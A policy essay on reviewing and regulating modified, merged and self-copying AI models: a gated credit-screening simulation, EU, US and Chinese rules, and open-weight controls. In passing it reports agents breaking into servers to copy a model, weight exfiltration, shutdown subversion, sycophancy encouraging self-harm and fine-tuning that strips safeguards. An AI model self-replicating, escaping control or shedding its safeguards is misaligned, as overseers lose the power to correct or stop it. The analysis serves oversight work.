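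This arithmetic supports Müller and colleagues' concern that behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. A review could also look for evidence in the model's internal activity. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a scanner that examines this activity for signs that someone has altered the model's safety training. Its author, a Google employee, released the scanner as open-source software. Such a scanner might identify a weakened model before it gives a harmful answer, but it looks for one known kind of change and might miss an unfamiliar fault.

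The argument is also weaker for harnesses than for weights. A reviewer can read a new instruction or piece of code and might notice that it skips a permission check, even if no test triggers the problem. But predicting how a model will respond to an instruction still takes testing.

### A gate in a simulated credit pipeline

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, argues that regulated lenders should let AI agents change only their harnesses, because the harness is the part a supervisor can review. The proposed system may change instructions, the logic for using tools, and how small units of work fit together, but not the model's weights.

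He tested the idea in a simulation of the alerts that a lender investigates before granting credit. Each alert concerned the customer's ownership chain and a possible match with, for example, bad press or a politically exposed person. The system had to flag or clear each alert, and to adapt when the rules changed partway through a stream of 23,000 synthetic alerts. A fixed rule with 2 per cent random errors stood in for the agent, and the proposed edits came from a random search, so the simulation tested the review process rather than a language model's ability to invent good changes.

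Some repairs need more than a new setting. In one case, the old rule flagged customers when the first owner in the chain held at least 25 per cent, while the new rule multiplied the stakes along the chain. If a person owns half of a company that owns 40 per cent of the customer, both stakes exceed 25 per cent, but the effective stake is only 20 per cent. No threshold for the old check reproduces the new rule, so the system had to replace the check with another from its library.

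Every edit had to pass a gate with two conditions. The first required a statistically significant reduction in the type of error that had prompted the edit. Let b be the number of past cases that the edit corrects, c the number that it newly gets wrong, and n the number where that type of error is possible. The reduction is

g = (b − c)/n,

and g − 1.96s had to be above zero, where s is the standard error of g. The second condition allowed the edit to spoil no more than 0.5 per cent of all the past cases that the current version handled correctly.

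In one run, a proposed edit would have stopped the system from treating formal designations as a reason to flag a case. Among 4,561 cases that the system should have cleared, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added four. This lowered the false alarm rate by 6.2 percentage points, which met the first condition. But the edit would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong (12.9 per cent), mostly by clearing people the system should have flagged, so the gate rejected it. The gate later accepted a new ownership check that lowered the false alarm rate by 26.3 percentage points and made only 0.31 per cent of correct decisions wrong.

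Across 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits. None of the admitted edits increased errors on a separate set of past cases, but Akhtyamov calls this a weak test because both sets came from the same stream and used the same rule.

The comparison with an ungated system, which accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases, is more informative. That system accepted 550 edits, of which 309 were harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10 per cent of the cases it should have flagged. Staff in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5 per cent of cleared ones, so the system could appear to improve by flagging fewer cases.

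The gate could also block good changes. After the largest change to the ownership rule, it rejected the correct repair in half the runs because random errors pushed the share of spoiled cases above the 0.5 per cent limit. Raising the limit to 1 per cent fixed this without admitting any harmful edits. People also had to write the new rule as a program and use it to relabel the past cases. With the old labels, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were the correct repair.

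### What the 540 logs record

The gate logged each change before putting it into use. Each entry recorded the harness's hash before and after the change and linked to the previous entry. All 540 logs from the experiments, with 43,814 entries in total, passed the check for missing or reordered entries. A supervisor would still need outside copies of the hashes to rule out a rewritten log.

The logs would not record changes by the model's provider. If a lender uses a model through another company's service, that company can replace the model while the lender's harness stays the same, and the agent might then behave differently. Changes in a tool's data or in how the model selects its words could also alter the agent's behavior without appearing in the logs.

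Akhtyamov therefore recommends fixed model versions, saved tool responses and regular tests with a fixed set of prompts. A lender that ran those prompts every morning could notice an unannounced change, although it might miss a rare fault. The log would then need to record the model version as well as the harness.

### Approval, staged release and rollback

The simulation had no human approver, and its logs listed the gate as the deployer. HarnessX separates the fixed checks from the proposer, but one language model both writes the edits and acts as the Critic. Even a fixed program is no more independent than the people who choose its tests and tolerances. It would be reasonable to let the gate handle routine edits and have someone outside the development team approve the gate's rules and any far-reaching change.

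A staged release can find faults that testing missed. Suppose people use a service a million times a day and the developer sends 1 per cent of that traffic to a new version. If the version has a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will appear within three days. But someone has to notice it, and if users can't recognise the fault and staff examine only 5 per cent of the outputs, it would take about two months to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

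During this period, the developer should also stop anyone from making further versions from the new one or training models on its outputs, so that a faulty version leaves few descendants. DarwinX (Zhang et al.) applies a similar rule, requiring a promising variant to pass a second round of tests before it can guide later evolution.

Rollback is easiest for a harness edit, since the developer can restore the earlier text. The developer can also unload an adapter, but can't remove one parent model from a finished merge. In each case, the developer should use provenance records to find and recall the faulty version's descendants. The search has to cover saved memories and training data too, because restoring an old harness does not remove what the agent wrote while the faulty one was running.

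Some developers may try to repair a faulty model instead of withdrawing it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that a patch meant to make a model unlearn something may remove the visible behaviour but leave traces that reappear when someone rewords a request or trains the model further. The repair therefore needs its own review, like any other modification.

### Changes approved in advance

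The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to AI-enabled medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls this the most developed external reference point for such arrangements. Under the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The 2025 edition of the guidance keeps these three parts. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application each time.

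The makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, used such a plan to update it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets, both for patients with the disease and for those without it. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The makers also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

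An authorised plan covers only the changes it describes. It does not give general permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*). If a change fails the plan's criteria, the guidance recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not make the change (*One Checkpoint, Many Runs*).

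This approach could work well for an AI agent with a narrow job. For a credit-screening agent, for example, a reviewer could approve the types of edit it may make, the gate's two conditions, and the past cases used for testing. The agent could then make many changes under one approval, which would lapse if the agent started a different job or its provider replaced the model.

General-purpose models are harder to cover. Fibresolve has one purpose, and its makers can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. A general-purpose model may write code in one conversation and give medical advice in the next, and no short list of targets covers everything it should avoid. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* also points out that these plans allow only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative devices. The developer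 of a base model is even less likely to anticipate every merge that strangers will make from it. But the developer could still promise to test its own updates in a particular way and to withhold any that fail.

### Is review too slow for daily updates?

A developer who improves an agent every day can't wait weeks for each approval. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost of reassessment often lead medical device manufacturers in the EU to sell devices whose AI models never change. Slow review can also reduce safety by delaying the repair of a known fault.

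But most changes do not need a slow review. In the credit simulation, reading all 7,449 proposals at ten minutes each would have taken a person about 1,240 hours. Reading only the 144 that passed the gate would have taken 24. Testing can be quick too. If each trial takes 30 seconds and 50 copies of the system run at once, 3,000 trials take half an hour, which is fast enough for a daily update. Three million trials would take nearly three weeks, so it makes sense to reserve tests of that size for changes that could cause serious harm or reach many people.

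The level of review should depend on what a change could affect, so developers need to judge this correctly. They can't rely on the size of a change or its stated purpose, because training a model for one narrow task can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests in other areas. Any change to a model's weights should therefore trigger the full set of safety tests. A developer might split a large change into many small ones to avoid a deeper review, but regularly comparing the model with the last fully reviewed version would reveal the combined effect. If a problem is urgent, the developer could restore that version immediately and review the repair afterwards.

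The objection is therefore strong against a full human review of every edit, but much weaker against a review that becomes more thorough as a change's scope, persistence and spread increase. Daily changes to the weights of a very widely used model would still be hard to review, because each version would be replaced before anyone had time to look for rare faults. Developers of such models may have to release updates less often.

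## What do existing laws and policies already require?

None of the rules described below requires all three safeguards: human approval before a system copies itself, a record of every modified model's ancestry, and a safety review before developers combine or release modified models. The European Union comes closest, but its strictest rules cover only the most capable models, and most people who fine-tune or merge someone else's model take on no duties by doing so. California has a narrower law in force, and several stricter American bills are still proposals.

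### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and another for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the first set. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

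The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole EU market. The provider, usually the developer that puts the model on the market, must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

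### Copying without approval

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act includes, among systemic risks, the possibility that models may copy themselves or train other models. It therefore covers one way models can inherit traits from other models, as well as self-replication. Recitals explain the law's purpose but do not create duties by themselves.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out practical steps to address this concern. Its safety chapter, drafted by working groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and Schaake, applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers who don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

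Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI systems among the possible causes. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and must not continue to develop, release or use a model that fails them. A signatory that can justify its safeguards could therefore accept a model that can copy itself, without anyone having to approve each copy.

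The Code also counts a model taking its own weights out of secure storage as an insider threat, alongside spying or sabotage by staff. Signatories must choose security measures with insider threats in mind, except for models less capable than one anyone can already download.

If a model exfiltrates its own weights, the signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the dates, the harm and the chain of events, but they need not include the number of successors the copy left.

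An agent could also replicate without triggering the rule on weights. In the Palisade experiments, Claude agents copied a Qwen model, so their own weights did not move. Their break-in might still count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has the same reporting deadline. An agent that copied only its harness, using an account it already had, might not cause a reportable incident.

Under the AI Act, a further copy of an existing model does not count as a new release. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, and later copies are legally the same model, no matter who or what started them.

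California's SB 53 (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research count it among the recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. The law lists a model evading its developer's or user's control as one way a catastrophe could happen. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control, or the theft or escape of model weights, qualifies only if it causes death or injury. A copy that ran on a hijacked server without hurting anyone might therefore never have to be reported in California, although the European Code would give a signatory five days to report it.

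New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024), a non-binding document from a national standards committee, lists self-replication among the ways AI might escape human control. Like the European recital, it identifies a risk without setting up an approval procedure. The red line scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024 was much stricter but has no legal force.

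### Who has to document a model

Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU must normally keep two sets of documents up to date. The first is for regulators, who can ask to see it, and covers the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The second is for companies that build products on the model, and covers its capabilities, its limits and where its training data came from.

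These documents would fill in some fields of a provenance record, particularly those on data and testing. But the European Commission does not list parent models or file hashes among the required contents, and neither set has to be public, so someone who found a fault in a base model could not search them for models derived from it. Providers must publish a summary of the training content, which could help identify models that share a faulty dataset.

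Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce either set of documents unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy.

A company that modifies its own model doesn't usually create a new model in law. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model, because techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Twenty versions that one company develops from the same run could therefore count as one model. The provider must keep its documents current, but the Commission's guidelines do not call for a separate record of each version. For models with systemic risk, the Code also requires signatories to describe each version they release or use, including how its risks and safeguards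 differ from those of the others.

Someone other than the original provider who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

### Working through the one-third test

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the training compute of many large language models:

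C ≈ 6PD,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The table applies the test to four modifications by another developer.

| Modification | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | Above one third? |
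|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | 40% | Yes |
| Fine-tune on 500 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²² | 3.3% | No |
| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | Less than 0.0001% | No |
| Merge by averaging with another fine-tune | None | 0% | No |

A fine-tune on 500 billion tokens is very large, but it reaches only a tenth of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently cross it, and expects the number to grow as people use more compute.

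The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much new ability a model could have gained, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model's safeguards have weakened. In the Dolly experiment, the single pass of training that weakened three models' safeguards would have used a tiny fraction of the compute originally used to train them.

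Several small modifications can also add up. If three developers in turn each train the model with 30 per cent of the original compute, none of them crosses the threshold, even though together they have used 90 per cent.

A developer who can't find out or estimate the original compute must instead use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and otherwise a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²). In the example, the fixed threshold is about seven times lower than the relative one. A fine-tune on 700 billion tokens would exceed it, but would be well within the limit if the developer knew the original compute.

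### Why merges escape

Averaging two models of this size takes around 16 billion simple operations. On the most natural reading of the test, none of them counts as training compute.

Under the guidelines, the compute that went into a merged model's parents counts when a provider works out whether the model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP and so poses a systemic risk. The guidelines do not clearly extend this rule to the one-third test, but extending it would make little difference to ordinary merges. For example, if both parents are fine-tunes of the same base model, each trained on another 100 billion tokens, merging the second into the first would add at most the second parent's fine-tuning compute. That is 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.7 per cent of the base model's compute. A merge would reach the one-third threshold only if the second parent had a large training run of its own.

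A merged model can still become dangerous without any training, as Li and colleagues showed with models they had tampered with. The Commission could treat the person who made such a merge as a provider, because the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly, and compute is only an indication of that. But the Commission would first have to learn of the merge, and the person who made it would have no obvious reason to report it.

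The two rules can also give awkward results together. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and two developers each fine-tune it with another 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Each fine-tuned model totals 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold for systemic risk. If a third person merges them and counts the base model once, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The merged model would be presumed to pose a systemic risk, although neither fine-tuned model was, and the person who merged them might not count as its provider.

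In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count towards the student's total, although the compute used to generate private training data does. A student could therefore learn from a model with systemic risk and still stay below the threshold.

In the recall example, the developers of the legal fine-tune, the merge and the student would not become providers unless their own step involved a very large amount of training. The EU's documents would describe the two companies' base models, but not the three models that needed to be recalled.

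Even a developer who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and its new training data. Those records would be enough to reconstruct a model's lineage if every developer who modified it kept them, but the threshold exempts nearly all of these developers. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The modified model is then presumed to have systemic risk too, and its new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

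### Review before release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the closest match to the review that Müller and colleagues want. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. If the signatory later makes a deliberate change to the model that seriously undermines those reasons, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

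Such changes include further training, access to more tools and more computing power while the model is running. A new harness could therefore trigger a review even if the weights stayed the same. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they chose in advance, such as after a set period or amount of training. This resembles a review whose depth depends on the change, but the company proposing the change also judges whether it is serious enough for a full assessment.

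The Code reduces this conflict of interest in two ways. Signatories can meet its rules on responsibility by, among other things, putting a senior manager who does not also run research or products in charge of monitoring risk. They must also give independent evaluators access to the model after release, unless the model qualifies as similar to or safer than one that has already passed an assessment.

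To qualify for that exception, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario from the model it is compared with, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and have no known differences that could materially increase the risk. A fine-tuned model that refuses fewer requests than before could easily meet the benchmark condition, because it need not be any more capable. It would fail the last condition only if the provider had noticed the change in refusals.

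SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. The law does not require anyone outside the company to approve the release.

The companies' frameworks treat these questions differently, and the companies can rewrite them. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set thresholds for self-improvement but left autonomous replication for further research. It also covered updated or distilled models whose abilities had increased unexpectedly. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them, modify them or shut them down. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since rewritten, called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and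 similar improvements, even if no single change was large, so it would cover gradual changes that the one-third test misses.

SB 53 gives such promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though a developer can still weaken its framework.

### Changes to high-risk systems

The EU's rules for high-risk systems depend on a modification's effect, so they could cover a small change that the compute test would miss. They do not apply yet. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postpones them to late 2027 and 2028 so that technical standards can be ready.

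Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. A later change is likely to count as a "substantial modification" if the assessment did not anticipate it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. Whoever makes the change can then become the provider of a new system. Schnurr (2026) works through several cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, part of a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, and they could benefit from light duties.

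In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. He finds it harder to classify routine retraining on the past year's applications, or a lower cut-off for the shortlist. Lowering the cut-off can change the system's risks without any new code or data.

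The vendor might also replace the language model inside the system with a newer one. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the provider anticipated it in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. This approach resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices and has the same weakness when a provider can't predict what will change.

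In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of an operation. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to set alarm thresholds for patients recovering on the ward. The fourth uses the third's output to allocate beds. The first vendor updates its system under a plan that the original assessment covered. The update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the second and third systems may now receive estimates outside the range their vendors tested. The combination has changed, although no single system has undergone a substantial modification. The legal test applies to one system at a time, so it leaves the same gap as reviewing adapters separately.

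A company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the assistant's purpose. But an agent with access to a company's files and software might start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding it should. Schnurr thinks the current rule suits such cases poorly, because it was written for cases where a person chose the new purpose. A general-purpose assistant also has no original high-risk assessment to compare a change against.

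He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. For example, staff in a personnel department might become providers by using a general assistant to summarise applications, even if they still rank the candidates themselves. His concern about paperwork is fair, but it is weaker for agents that can act without a person checking each step.

### Stricter bills in the United States and Britain

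Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned in September 2026 to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act. The only published details came from a summary he gave CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*). The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

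This approval rule applies more to self-modification than to copying, though the agency would also set controls to stop models from escaping laboratories. It would license the training and deployment of models and place independent auditors inside the leading companies. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, could face criminal penalties.

The bill's scope would depend largely on how it defined self-improvement. A ban limited to changes in weights would not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes only its agents' code. A ban on any lasting improvement might cover an agent that saves notes between sessions. The published summary does not make clear which definition would apply, and it does not mention records of ancestry.

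*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that someone could easily modify to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A regulator would therefore have to consider what modified versions of a base model might do, as well as what the finished base model can do. The one-third test, by contrast, attaches duties to a modification only after someone has made it. The summary says the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, but it does not propose approving individual copies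 or recording which models they came from.

A third American proposal, the AI Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also addresses loss of control, according to Stix and colleagues. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as part of a wider push to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would not cover the models that copied themselves in the replication experiments, which were far from superintelligent.

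The table compares the main rules and proposals with the three demands.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Approval before copying | Record of ancestry | Review before combination or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Binding; fines possible since August 2026 | No | Partial: documents on training and data, with an open-source exemption | Only for models with systemic risk |
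| Commission's one-third test | Non-binding guidance used in enforcement | No | Exempts nearly all outside modifiers | No |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | No, but signatories assess the risk and report escaped weights | Partial: descriptions of versions released or used | Yes, for serious changes by the provider |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Law passed; applies from late 2027 or 2028 | No | No general record of parent models | Yes, for substantial modifications, one system at a time |
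| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No, but developers report some losses of control | No | Published report, without outside approval |
| Company frameworks | Voluntary, though SB 53 makes large developers follow what they publish | No general rule | No general rule | Varies by company |
| Khanna's bill | Planned in September 2026 | For self-improvement; controls against escape | Not in the published summary | Licences for training and deployment |
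| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposed | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Review of advanced models by a new agency |

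## Can the rules reach models that anyone can download and modify?

A developer that offers a model only as an online service can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses these two releases to explain why open weights are harder to govern.

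The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing it but can't delete the copies people already have or see who is running them. Users can switch off any safeguard outside the model, such as a filter on its answers. They can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, and people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned for this purpose. Nobody knows how many more exist in private. Someone who merges two models on a home computer leaves no trace unless they publish the result. Even if Boudry is right to call all these people breeders, no regulator could ask each of them for a provenance record.

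Controls therefore have to apply before a model is published, or at places that many users depend on. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

### Platforms, clouds and chips

Hosting platforms are probably the best of these places, because one company can set conditions for a very large number of models. Hugging Face could refuse uploads that lack a provenance record and compare each model's weights with those of well-known base models to check the declared parent. It could also remove a model that turned out to be faulty and warn the people who had downloaded it. But these measures would not affect models that people host elsewhere or send to one another directly.

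Heavy liability could make platforms too cautious. According to Lawfare, a site that covers law and national security, the Trump administration has considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A platform facing that risk might remove every Chinese model, and every model derived from one, without reviewing any of them.

Rules on cloud companies and chip suppliers can reach people who need a lot of computing power. A US rule described in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* requires chip suppliers to get government permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. The rule is not aimed at open weights, and a threshold of that size would miss nearly everyone who modifies them. One processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations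 a second could fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens in about 20 minutes, and merging models would take even less time.

The largest open models, such as GLM-5.2, are far too large to run on a home computer, so many users rent access from companies that host them. Those companies could refuse to run recalled versions, but this control would weaken as smaller models improved. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

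### Licences and liability

A licence could require anyone who modifies a model to keep a provenance record and to impose the same condition on later users. Open weights don't necessarily come with unrestricted rights to modify or redistribute them (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). But Epoch AI lists several leading models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as unrestricted. Their developers have given up most of their power to impose such conditions on the copies already released.

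Even a strict licence works only if the model's owner notices a breach and acts on it. The licence would probably influence a bank that builds a product on the model, but not an anonymous attacker.

Making companies liable for harm caused by modified versions of their models could change what they do before release. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Suppose a company releases a model, a stranger removes its safeguards, and a third person uses the modified version to commit fraud. The company could say that other people caused the harm, but it could hardly claim that the removal was unforeseeable when thousands of such modified models are already circulating. If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would have a reason to test what their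 models can do after hostile fine-tuning, as well as in their original form.

This would affect companies with money and a reputation to lose. It would do little about anonymous modifiers, and small developers might stop publishing because they couldn't bear the risk. Victims would also have to show which model the harmful one came from, which ancestry tests can't always establish.

### Training a model to resist modification

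Developers can also try to make the weights themselves harder to misuse, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk. In one case the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

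Filtering an entire scientific field out of a model's training data seems to give more lasting protection than filtering to change a tendency, such as how readily the model refuses harmful requests. The method is therefore poorly suited to preventing replication. An agent copies itself using ordinary skills like moving files, installing software and starting servers, and a coding assistant without those skills would be nearly useless. Filtering might instead make a model reluctant to copy itself, but that reluctance would be a tendency, so later training could probably remove it.

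Other methods change the training procedure to make harmful fine-tuning harder. It is difficult to tell how well they work because research teams have used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation and introduces a common set of tests for these methods.

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process sufficiently difficult. That would deter casual users, but a single skilled person who succeeded could publish the modified model for everyone else to download for free.

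### How much time would a rule for closed models buy?

Regulators could exempt open models and focus on closed ones. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). The value of such a rule depends on how soon open models match the capabilities of closed ones. Estimates of this lag from Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute vary with the skill tested.

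| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January and the law makes its developer block that ability. On the May 2026 estimate, people could download an open model with the same ability in early May. For a cyber ability, they might have to wait until July.

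Something similar may already have happened with the skills that replication requires. Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in the Palisade experiments, came out in February 2026. By June, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, though on longer exercises it only matched a model from November 2025. These tests did not measure replication, so GLM-5.2 might still be worse than Opus 4.6 at copying models.

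The gap may be larger than four months suggests. It averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

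A rule for closed models could also narrow the gap between closed and open models. If reviews delayed every closed model by three months and open developers kept to their schedules, a four-month gap would shrink to one. But open developers might also slow down if they rely on distilling closed models, as American officials allege some Chinese companies do.

Some users would switch to open models if closed ones were restricted. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports growing interest in open models afterwards. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. Most of that period came before the restrictions, so price and quality probably explain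 much of the fall.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix important software, but that is too little time to set up a new system of regulation. The EU gave providers of existing general-purpose models two years to comply with its rules.

### The case against mandatory registration and review

Registration and review would burden researchers who study these risks. If each of the 20 fine-tunes in Fraser and colleagues' experiment had needed a day of paperwork, the paperwork would have taken four working weeks.

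Much independent safety research would be impossible without open weights. Zhu and colleagues needed them for their ancestry test, and Han and Takahashi needed them to repair weakened fine-tunes. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study a model close to the frontier. If review led companies to publish fewer models, the public would know less about how traits pass from one model to another.

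Defenders use open models as well. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal group can.

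Another objection is that review gives the reviewer great power. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Nobody could have disabled an open-weight model this way. An agency that had to approve every merge would have similar power over thousands of small developers, and could use it to protect large companies or punish critics. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

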